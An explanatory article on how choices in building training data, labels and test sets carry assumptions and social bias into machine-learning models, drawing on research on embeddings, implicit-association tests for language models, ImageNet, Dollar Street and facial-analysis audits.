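# How training data choices carry builders' assumptions and bias into deployed models

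## What training data is and where people's choices enter it

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. The result is a model, and the examples are its training data. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and police forces use them to search for faces. For every model, people decided which examples to gather, what to record about them, which ones to throw away and what answer to count as right. Their assumptions went into the data too, usually without anyone writing them down.

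### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, each example comes with an answer, called its label. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of an imaginary loan-approval system. A team collects records of past borrowers. The inputs, or features, are each person's income, occupation, debts, and number of credit cards, and the label is whether the person paid the loan back.

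Training starts with a model whose internal numbers are mostly arbitrary. The model takes in one borrower's features and produces a score between 0 and 1. The objective function, a formula the team has chosen, measures how far the score is from the label, and the training program adjusts the internal numbers to reduce that distance slightly. After many rounds, the scores are fairly close to the labels, and the team can run the model on people whose outcomes aren't yet known.

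Human annotators or automatic rules supply the labels, and training pushes the model to reproduce them without checking whether they are true. For that reason, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, prefer the term "target labels" to the customary "ground truth". If a clerk entered "defaulted" for borrowers who paid late but in full, the model will learn the clerk's rule.

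A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns from text, much of it from the web, cut into words and pieces of words. Its task is to predict the next piece from the ones before it. The correct answer is whatever the original writer put next, so nobody has to label the data at this stage. Over trillions of predictions, the model picks up grammar, facts and the writers' habits of association. If most writers continue a sentence about a nurse with "she", then "she" is the better prediction. Developers then train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its own replies, which come from people or from other models, so this later stage does use labels in the ordinary sense.

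### The test set

To find out how well a model does, builders hold back some examples and measure it on those. Suresh and Guttag's imaginary bank has 1,000 records. It uses 600 to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it, and the remaining 300 as a test set, which it leaves untouched until the end. The test set shows whether the model has found a pattern or only memorised its training examples, as long as the two sets don't overlap. Google's *Datasets*, a page from the company's introductory course, describes a spam filter that did suspiciously well on its test set because copies of the same emails were in the training set.

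Even a clean split between training and test data can't reveal a gap that runs through the whole collection. A bank learns whether somebody repays only if it lent them the money, so its records hold no outcomes for the people it turned away. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this as the problem of selective labels. If the bank's records are divided at random, the refused applicants are missing from both the training set and the test set. The test score may be excellent, and accurate for people like past borrowers, but it doesn't measure how well the model works for other applicants, whom it will also have to score after deployment, when the bank uses it on real cases.

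Collections also differ from one another more than their size would suggest. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained neural networks to tell which of several image datasets a picture came from, repeating a 2011 experiment on newer datasets that were larger, more diverse and, they hoped, less biased. The networks identified the source with over 80% accuracy in most cases. The way each team gathered its pictures had left patterns that the networks could detect. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists later uses of the same experiment on brain scans, licence plates and text. These patterns are not necessarily harmful, and high accuracy in this experiment does not show whom they would harm. But a test set taken from the same collection as the training set contains the same patterns, so a model that relies on them will not score lower on that test.

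### Counting errors

To turn a model's score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the output counts as an alert. Suppose a bank runs its model on 1,000 borrowers and later finds that 100 of them defaulted. The base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined, is 10%. With the threshold at 0.5, the results (invented for the arithmetic) might look like this.

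| | Defaulted (100) | Repaid (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags (170)** | 80 true positives | 90 false positives |
| **Model does not flag (830)** | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

"Positive" means only that the model flagged the case. The false positive rate is the share of cases the model should not flag that it flags anyway. Here, it flagged 90 of the 900 people who repaid, or 10%. People often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 90 of 170, or 53%.

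Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the false positives to 27 and the true positives to 60. The bank would then wrongly flag fewer reliable borrowers but miss 40 defaulters instead of 20. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that a higher threshold generally lowers both counts. A threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when the thing sought is rare. The bank, or whoever has power over it, has to decide which mistake is worse, because the model can't determine that.

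The base rate matters just as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 borrowers default, with the threshold still at 0.5 and the model as good as in the table, the model catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so about 93% of its flags are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, can hide this. Google's *Classification* points out that at a base rate of 1%, a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but useless.

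### Three senses of "bias"

Someone who asks whether the bank's model is biased may be asking whether its numbers are systematically off. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from lending. Credit records count repayments to formal banks, but immigrant communities have, at least historically, done more of their borrowing informally, so the records may understate how reliably people in those communities repay. This is statistical bias, a consistent gap between the data and the world as it currently is.

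A model's error rates can also differ between groups. Course notes from the University of Toronto include an example, scaled up here to 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 520 people have the outcome the tool is meant to predict and 480 do not; in group B, 450 do and 550 do not. The tool flags 600 people in A and 500 in B, and 80% of the flags are correct in both groups. But it wrongly flags 120 of the 480 people in A who don't have the outcome (25%), compared with 100 of the 550 in B (18%).

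Better engineering would not simply remove that gap. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *h* for the share of true cases that the model catches, and *v* for the share of its flags that are right. Then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *h*

If two groups have the same *h* and *v* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model never raises a wrong flag.

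The best-known dispute over algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk label. Yet a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that both findings were correct. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups have different base rates, no imperfect tool can make its high-risk labels equally reliable for both groups and also give them equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

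A model can make accurate predictions and still perpetuate unfairness in society. Black Americans have on average less wealth and income than white Americans, so a lending model with no access to race may still score them lower, and the scores may be accurate. If the gap in wealth comes from past discrimination, a bank that uses the scores carries that discrimination into new loans. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that crime could be measured perfectly. The data would be free of statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect the society that produced them, including its decisions about what to define as a crime. They call this societal bias, and Suresh and Guttag call it historical bias.

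Two people can agree on every number about a model and still disagree on whether it is biased. They can also disagree about where to look for the source of the bias. In June 2020 an image-sharpening program turned a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that the training photographs showed mainly white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if its data came from Senegal. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes the public fight that followed between LeCun and Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team. LeCun's remark was plausible as a point about sampling, but Suresh and Guttag object that saying "the data is biased" treats data as a fixed object and leaves out the process that produced it. In this case, people chose both the collection of faces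 and what to test the program on.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias as systematic deviation from some standard, so anyone who uses the word must say which standard they mean. By their account, the same student-support algorithm could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. From here on, "bias" without a qualifier means a systematic error or skew that affects groups of people or kinds of case unequally.

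### Where people choose

The remedy for a bias depends on where it came in. Suresh and Guttag compare two imaginary projects. In the first, a medical researcher's model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of more women and retrains it, and the gap shrinks. In the second, a co-worker's model rates job applicants from their CVs and marks women down. He adds many more women's CVs, and nothing changes. The heart-attack records had sound labels but too few women, whereas the hiring labels came from human ratings that already disfavoured women, so the added CVs carried the same bias. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, collecting more data changes *s*, the function that draws the sample from the population, but not *t*, the function that turns the quality one cares about into a label one can record.

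Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of harm in developing and using a model. One of them, historical bias, exists before anyone collects data. People also choose the model's purpose before then, and that choice limits the actions its output can lead to. Tools for pretrial hearings, for example, typically inform a decision to release a defendant, set bail or detain. Mitchell and colleagues point out that courts could also send text-message reminders of court dates or pay for transport. A model can meet mathematical definitions of fairness even if nobody has considered those options.

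When builders choose their sources, they risk representation bias, in which the data includes too little about part of the population. This can happen even with perfect sampling. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a sample that matches the population gives the model little data about them. Filters also shape the data at this stage by removing material already collected. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of blocklists, which are meant to keep toxic text out of language models by dropping web pages that contain listed words, but which remove a disproportionate amount of text from and about minority groups.

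Measurement bias enters through categories and labels, because a label often records something easy to measure in place of what one wants to know, such as arrests in place of crimes. Small decisions about labelling can also change a dataset. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, by following its documented procedure, they got a dataset with different statistical properties. Paullada and colleagues trace most of the difference to how much agreement between annotators the researchers required before accepting a label. Builders may also assume that categories mean the same thing for everybody, which Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. In a study of posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, annotators from the community recognised that lines that looked like threats were lyrics by a local rapper.

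The training method can also introduce bias (learning bias), as can the test used to evaluate the model (evaluation bias). Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common set of test faces and 4.4% in another, so a program could fail badly on them and still get a good overall score. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than the problem it was built to solve, as when courts use predictions of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence. A related problem is distribution shift, where the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on.

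Even a rule that uses no training data can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two more weeks for school to start. Stinson, who reports the case, once supervised an exam that assigned students to halls the same way. It did no harm there because every hall had the same desks and lighting.

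Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996, in "Bias in Computer Systems", that values enter computer systems in these ways. They distinguished pre-existing bias, which comes from society or from the designers themselves; technical bias, which comes from the limits of machines and from forcing vague ideas into exact terms; and emergent bias, which appears when users differ from those the designers expected. Stinson finds the scheme a good start but too coarse. Street Bump, a phone app that reported potholes to help a city allocate road repairs, favoured richer neighbourhoods because more people there owned smartphones, and this bias could fit any of the three categories. Stinson prefers to separate the question of where a bias is located from who is to blame for it, since careful people with good intentions can still build a biased system.

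Pre-existing bias, in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, includes assumptions that designers do not know they hold. Google's course gives the example of a developer who builds a gesture-recognition model and treats a shake of the head as "no", although the gesture means "yes" in some parts of the world.

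## What people picture first, and what it shows about shared assumptions

Designers can sometimes catch an assumption of this kind by asking for an example of something without giving any details. Google News Initiative's *Bias in Machine Learning*, a short lesson for journalists, tells readers to close their eyes and picture a shoe. According to the lesson, most will picture a trainer or perhaps a man's leather shoe, and fewer will picture a woman's high heel. A default association is what a person thinks of first when given only a word.

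The lesson cites no survey, but Google had a large collection of shoe drawings from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw a named object while a neural network tries to guess it. Jana and Lovejoy (2017), in *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset*, looked at more than 115,000 of these drawings. The overwhelming majority resembled a trainer, and the network had learned to recognise only that style as a shoe. Quartz's *Google explains how artificial intelligence becomes biased against women and minorities* retells the story from a Google video, in which players drew a man's shoe and the system failed to recognise high heels. Neither account gives the number of drawings that showed heels.

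Players of this game want the network to guess correctly before the time runs out, so they have a reason to draw the plainest, most recognisable shoe, whatever they are wearing themselves. Their drawings therefore don't quite show their first thoughts, though their reasons for drawing trainers made no difference to the network.

Defaults also vary from place to place. When Jana and Lovejoy overlaid thousands of drawings, cats looked much alike across cultures, but chairs faced forwards in some countries and sideways in others, and mug handles pointed in different directions. A team from one country could all picture a chair the same way without noticing that they were making an assumption. The game was available only in English at the time, and the drawings of faces came overwhelmingly from the United States and Europe. ImageNet's photographs are skewed in the same direction.

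### A good score with every heel missed

Suppose a team trains a shoe detector on 1,000 pictures of shoes, 950 flat and 50 high-heeled, along with pictures of other things. The team then tests it on another 1,000 shoes in the same proportions. A model that accepts every flat shoe and rejects every heel scores 95% accuracy. If the team adds 1,000 pictures of hats and chairs to the test and the model rejects them all, its accuracy rises to 97.5%, even though it still misses every heel. In a shop where half the shoes have heels, it would fail to recognize half of them.

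A model might learn to recognize heels from fifty pictures, especially if it has already trained on millions of other images. But the team couldn't tell from the overall score whether its model had. Someone would have to think of heels and score them separately.

Adding people to the team helps only if they don't all overlook the same things. Suppose five builders review the plan for the dataset, and each has a probability of 0.3 of overlooking heels. If their oversights are independent, the probability that all five miss them is

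0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243, or 0.24%

If the reviewers share a blind spot, they all miss heels whenever one of them does, so the probability that they all miss heels is 30%, more than 120 times as high as if their misses were independent. Adding a sixth or a tenth reviewer with the same blind spot would not lower it.

Real teams presumably fall somewhere in between. If the five think alike in a tenth of cases and independently in the rest, they will all miss the heels about 3.2% of the time, and nearly all of those misses will come from the cases where they think alike. In a 2020 field experiment on programmers, Cowgill and colleagues found that prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, so some overlap of this kind does occur.

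### Typical birds and typical scientists

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked American students to rate a long list of things by how good an example each was of its category. The students largely agreed with one another. They rated a robin as a much better example of a bird than a penguin, though they all knew that a penguin is a bird. Rosch argued that some members of a category are more typical than others, and that the typical ones come to mind first.

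For social categories, the longest record comes from children's drawings. *The Development of Children's Gender-Science Stereotypes* (Miller, Nolla and colleagues, 2018) pooled 78 American studies in which children drew a scientist, with 20,860 drawings clear enough to show the scientist's sex. In the earliest study, from 1966 to 1977, 28 of nearly 5,000 children drew a woman. Men made up 99.4% of the scientists in that study and an average of 72% in studies from 1985 to 2016. Most of the evidence for change comes from the first study. Without it, the trend over the later decades is too weak to rule out chance.

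The change with age is clearer. In the studies from 1985 onwards, six-year-olds drew a man 54% of the time and sixteen-year-olds 82%. Among girls, the figure rose from 30% to 75%. Miller and colleagues think the youngest children know little about scientists and draw their own sex, then learn to associate scientists with men from school and the media. A general habit of drawing men doesn't explain the older children's drawings. In one study, 206 primary-school pupils were asked to draw a scientist, a vet and a teacher, and 66% of the scientists were men, compared with 40% of the vets and 25% of the teachers.

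In 2013 women made up 49% of American biological scientists, 35% of chemists and 11% of physicists and astronomers, so a figure of 72% men is not an absurd summary of the sciences. The drawings from the 1960s and 1970s were much less accurate. Fewer than 1% of the children drew a woman, though women already made up 28% of biological scientists and 8% of chemists in 1960. A plausible reason is that each child draws only one scientist. If children tend to draw the most common kind, nearly all the drawings can show men even when a substantial minority of scientists are women.

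If 60% of the shoes in a town are flat and everyone draws the most common type, a model trained on the drawings will get no examples of heels. Builders who think up their training examples can therefore end up with data more uniform than the world they had in mind, even when they are right about what is common.

### The default person in web text

Researchers can use word embeddings to look for defaults in text. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program computes for each word from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. To compare two words, researchers treat their lists as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. In embeddings from a web collection of over 630 billion words, "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

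*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) used those embeddings to compare 30 words for people, such as "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.465. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium. The differences were smaller but in the same direction for 538 words describing personality (0.286) and 252 verbs for things people do (0.264).

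English speakers' long-standing use of "he" and "man" for people in general doesn't fully explain the result, because the pattern remained when Bailey and colleagues removed such words. Words for men also didn't occur significantly more often than words for women in the collection. Women are about half of humanity, so population numbers don't justify this default either.

A second, less expected result was that words for women were closer to traits stereotypically attributed to women, such as "compassionate", than to those attributed to men. Words for men were about equally close to both sets. Writers seem to use words for men in the same contexts as the whole range of human traits, and words for women in the same contexts as a narrower set. However, embeddings record how people write, and Bailey and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern comes from features of English or from who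 writes most of the web.

### What writers leave unsaid

Text is also a poor record of how often things happen, because people rarely write down what they expect readers to take for granted. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. In the text they studied, "murdered" occurred far more often than "exhaled", so a program that used word counts to estimate how often events happen would rate murder as more common than exhaling.

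The same habit affects descriptions. Someone listing what is in a fruit bowl writes "bananas" if they are yellow and "green bananas" if they are green, mentioning the colour when it is unusual. A phrase may therefore be rare because the thing it describes is rare, or because the thing is so ordinary that nobody mentions it.

The sentence "The doctor administered the test" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but a photograph of the doctor usually suggests one. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues compared gender associations in images and text. They collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse", "banker" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the gender of the faces. For text, they used embeddings from Google News.

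On the scale Guilbeault and colleagues used, −1 means all women and 1 means all men. Across the 685 occupations they could match with US census data, the census average was 0.08, or about 54% men. The images overstated the share of men, averaging 0.15, or about 57.5%, while the text averaged 0, or an even balance. The researchers also asked 2,500 people which gender they associated with each category. The images were closer to the answers than the text was, overshooting by 0.025 while the text undershot by 0.084. Because the text scores aren't proportions, the researchers had to rescale them to make the comparison, but the results held under other ways of rescaling.

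The researchers also had 423 Americans look up occupations on Google and then rate which gender they associated with each. People who searched for images had stronger gender associations afterward than people who searched for text. A model trained on pictures from the web learns from the same kind of images that shifted these people's views.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, team members Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan followed this up with a question that has a firmer factual answer, the ages of working women and men. The US census shows no systematic age gap between them, but the researchers found that women looked younger than men across about 1.4 million online images and videos, most markedly in high-status and well-paid occupations. When they had ChatGPT write CVs, it made the women younger and less experienced. The default here doesn't match the facts, so it can't simply reflect how common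 something is.

### Testing people for associations

People may be unaware of their own associations or unwilling to admit them, so psychologists often measure them indirectly. The best-known method is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. A person sorts words using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairings. Most people sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and the score is based on the difference in reaction time.

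*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) lists typical effect sizes for people: 1.35 for flowers and insects, 1.10 for associating men with careers and women with family, 0.93 for associating men with science and women with the liberal arts, and 0.86 for associating white Americans with pleasant words and Black Americans with unpleasant ones.

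Researchers still dispute what these scores mean. Critics say they are unreliable, because when people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.5, which is too low for judging an individual. Critics also say the scores predict behaviour weakly. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Oswald and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.15 between IAT scores and racial or ethnic discrimination, so the scores account for roughly 2% of the variation in discrimination between people. Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek replied in 2015 that effects this small can still matter when they affect many people, or the same person many times.

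Keith Payne and colleagues offered a different reply in 2017, without assuming that the test uncovers a fixed private attitude. They argued that the average score of a city or country can stay steady while individuals' scores change, because the average reflects surroundings that people share. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe growing support for a similar view, that people learn associations from things that regularly occur together around them.

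Some evidence for this comes from words unrelated to social groups. People rate the verb "cause" as neutral, but it usually appears near words like "damage" and "illness", and people respond to it as negative on implicit measures. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, report parallel patterns for social groups. Words for women occur more often with words about nursing, and words for men with words about doctors. Many such pairings also appear in children's books and television. If this view is right, five builders who grew up with the same books could share an association without any of them being prejudiced in the ordinary sense, and testing each builder individually would be a poor way to detect it.

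### Testing embeddings and images

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the test for text in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosines. It needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (say, science and arts), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (say, male and female). The first step is to work out how much closer each target word *w* is to *A* than to *B*:

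*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = [average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over all words in *X* and *Y*

Suppose "physics" and "chemistry" have *s* values of 0.08 and 0.04, and "poetry" and "dance" have −0.06 and −0.02 (invented numbers). The pairs average 0.06 and −0.04, a difference of 0.10. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.062, so *d* is about 1.6.

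On real embeddings from the web, Caliskan and colleagues found a *d* of 1.24 for science with men and arts with women. They also found that female names went more with family than with careers, and that African-American names went more with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. The 1.24 isn't on the same scale as the human figure of 0.93, because the spread in the WEAT formula is between words, while in the human test it comes from people's reaction times.

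The formula also subtracts twice, which can hide where an association lies. A high *d* may mean that science words are close to words for men, that arts words are close to words for women, or both. Bailey and colleagues point out that a WEAT score could not have revealed the one-sided pattern they found, in which only the words for women leaned towards a stereotype.

Steed and Caliskan used the same formulas on two image models trained without human labels. They also had one of the models, iGPT, complete cropped pictures of artificial faces. Of 40 completions of five male faces, 42.5% had suits or other career clothing. Of 40 completions of five female faces, 52.5% had bikinis or low-cut tops. The model had learned from ImageNet's photographs, which came from the internet, and what people chose to photograph and post was enough to produce the pattern.

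### Models that pass the explicit tests

Developers now train chatbots not to express prejudice, and the training works well on direct questions. One standard test includes questions such as which of two people, one Black and one white, failed to work hard enough, without giving enough information to answer. GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and seven other models an indirect test modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

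A prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. In one run, GPT-4 had to put "boy" or "girl" after 14 school subjects. It gave "boy" to five of the seven sciences and "girl" to five of the seven humanities. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1, so that 0 means no lean and 1 means a perfect stereotype:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

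In another run, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes, although the one for sexual orientation favoured gay people. Larger models tended to show stronger associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports the same tendency in medical topics, with an average score of 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

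Associations matter most if they affect decisions. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent profiles of a young couple, Ben and Julia, and then asked which should lead a workshop on management and which a workshop on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Over many such choices, a one-point rise in the association score went with 2.68 times the odds of a decision against the marginalised group. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the decisions closely mirrored the word lists and GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

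Training against open prejudice may even make hidden prejudice worse. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment, the training meant to make a model follow human values, increased implicit bias in the models' output. They attribute this to the models becoming less sensitive to race as a topic. Letting a model reason before it answers has helped in some cases. Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

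| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. When Apsel and Jones replaced the social groups with words like "cause" and "restore", reasoning made no significant difference to any model. That fits their suggestion that some models, when they reason, apply what they have learned about prejudice in particular but still rely on associations in general. All of these models are more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

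### Frequency, prejudice and first answers

A default can reflect how common something is or how people regard it, and the data may look the same either way. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*, imagines a programmer whose training data shows older people doing badly with computers. The cause may be a skewed sample, prejudiced labels or a real gap in skill, which may itself come from how others have treated older people. A model would learn the same rule in all three cases.

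Sometimes a count can separate these cases. Sales figures would show whether trainers outnumber heels, and the census shows that working women aren't younger than working men. But no count could show that "marvelous" belongs with white people, because that isn't a claim about how common anything is. GPT-4 must have got that association from the way people write. It learned the association as it learned everything else, from words that often occur together, and words can occur together often because the writers were prejudiced.

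Where a default comes from doesn't determine how much harm it does. For example, people can build a shoe detector that misses high heels without having anything against high heels.

A first answer reveals little about what a person believes or will do. Someone who pictures a trainer when asked to picture a shoe will agree at once that a stiletto is a shoe too, and a builder with the same default may still remember to photograph stilettos. Chatbots' answers also change with the question. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether female students should study science, with no male student for comparison, it said yes 91% of the time. When they asked it to check its earlier answers for bias, it largely failed to find any. Yet in an example in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT had to assign every word in a test to either "John" or "Sara", and its choices followed stereotypes. When it was then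 asked the question in the paper's title, it pointed out the bias itself.

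## Choosing what goes into a dataset and what is thrown out

Builders of large datasets usually collect examples in bulk, either by running a list of search terms through a search engine or by copying web pages, and then delete most of what they find. Their assumptions enter through the search terms and the rules for deleting. A team that never thought of high heels can still end up with thousands of pictures of them if a search for "shoe" returns them and no later step deletes them.

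### Starting from a list of nouns

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, shaped a decade of research on image recognition. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how its makers built it. They began with WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table comes under tables. They searched for each noun on several image search engines, sometimes translating it into other languages. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the pictures against a definition and selected those that fitted. The finished collection had about 14.2 million pictures of 21,841 concepts.

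The workers decided which pictures fitted a word, but the words themselves came from WordNet, which dates from the last century. It supplied 2,832 categories of people, some of them slurs. In 2009 ImageNet's makers dropped every category marked offensive or derogatory in its definition, but they missed many. Ten years later Yang and colleagues had 12 graduate students check the rest. The students judged 1,593 categories unsafe, including labels for religion and sexual orientation that aren't insults but may offend when a program applies them to a stranger. About 600,000 pictures carried one of these labels.

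Of the remaining 1,239 categories, Yang and colleagues thought only 158 could be identified in a picture. A photograph doesn't show whether someone is a philanthropist, so a worker asked to pick out philanthropists has to rely mostly on a notion of what they look like. Yang and colleagues planned to remove the unsafe categories, and ImageNet's 2021 release left out most of the categories for people. Fewer models learned from the categories for people than their number suggests, because most research used a subset of 1,000 categories with only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

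ImageNet's list of person categories may have survived for so long because people stop noticing how a standard dataset was made once it works. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) compares such datasets to infrastructure for this reason. Researchers rely on a popular dataset much as biologists rely on the fruit fly, because it is cheap and at hand, and they stop seeing its makers' decisions as choices. The paper proposes recovering those decisions by reading the papers that came with the datasets, interviewing the makers and watching people work in laboratories, but this is a research plan, not a finding. ImageNet's person categories fit the pattern well, but one case can't show how common it is.

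*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) found that about 45% of the ImageNet pictures whose country could be identified came from the United States. Shankar and colleagues could also identify the country for roughly two million of the nine million pictures in Google's Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States, 2% from India and 1% from China. These shares are estimates, because pictures with a known location may differ from the others. Shankar and colleagues also collected photographs of bridegrooms from people in Hyderabad, India. Models trained on ImageNet or Open Images recognized these men as bridegrooms with lower confidence than the grooms in the standard test sets.

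DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) give a reason for such results in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* They searched the photo site Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures. A wedding in India looks little like one in America, and a search for "wedding" mostly finds photographs tagged by English speakers. Translating the search terms, as ImageNet's makers did, helps, but the categories are still limited to those for which English has a noun.

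### Soap in Nepal and soap in Britain

DeVries and colleagues measured how these gaps affected people who used image recognition in 2019. They used photographs from Dollar Street, a project that sent photographers into 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each household's income. They tested five commercial systems, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one research model on photographs of 117 kinds of household object. A system scored a point if a human rater thought any of its five best guesses matched the label.

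All six image-recognition systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for American ones. Every system's top prediction for one picture of soap in a Nepalese home was food. Some objects look different from place to place, and others appear in unexpected surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

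Part of the gap may come from the test itself. Dollar Street labels some objects by their use, so "refrigerators" can include the pots a poor household uses to keep things cool, and a straw mat can be labeled "bed". A model that answers "straw mat" may then be marked wrong for a correct answer. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives each picture a second label naming the object itself, along with a short description of its function. The raters in the 2019 study also all lived in the United States, though DeVries and colleagues thought this made little difference.

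The income gap found in the systems of 2019 persists in newer ones, at least in research models. Most image recognition now uses vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures on the web and classify a picture by finding the words that fit it best. For *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained one using only pictures with English captions. It recognised 29.9% of objects from homes on less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from homes on $1,998 or more, a gap of 32.5 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019 because the categories, income brackets and scoring all differ.

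More data of the same kind hasn't closed the gap between income groups. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, and the gap stayed between 29 and 33 points. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs narrowed it by about one point in two of the models and widened it slightly in the third. Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement. The improvement is clearer in their other test, GeoDE, where the gap between world regions shrank at every model size. The extra data also helped one model identify which country a Dollar Street picture came from, raising its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% with the same amount of computing, presumably because things that are rare on the web appear often enough in 100 billion examples for a model to learn them.

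Better models alone don't close the gap either. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well a model will perform on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, reports that stronger models improve on pictures from homes at every income level but gain more points on those from richer homes. The models in these studies are much smaller than today's leading commercial systems, which may do better.

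### Faces, and where developers work

Collections of faces had a similar skew. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, examined two standard sets of test faces and is the source of the small shares of dark-skinned women given earlier. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of one set and 79.6% of the other. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more even set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and used it to test three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

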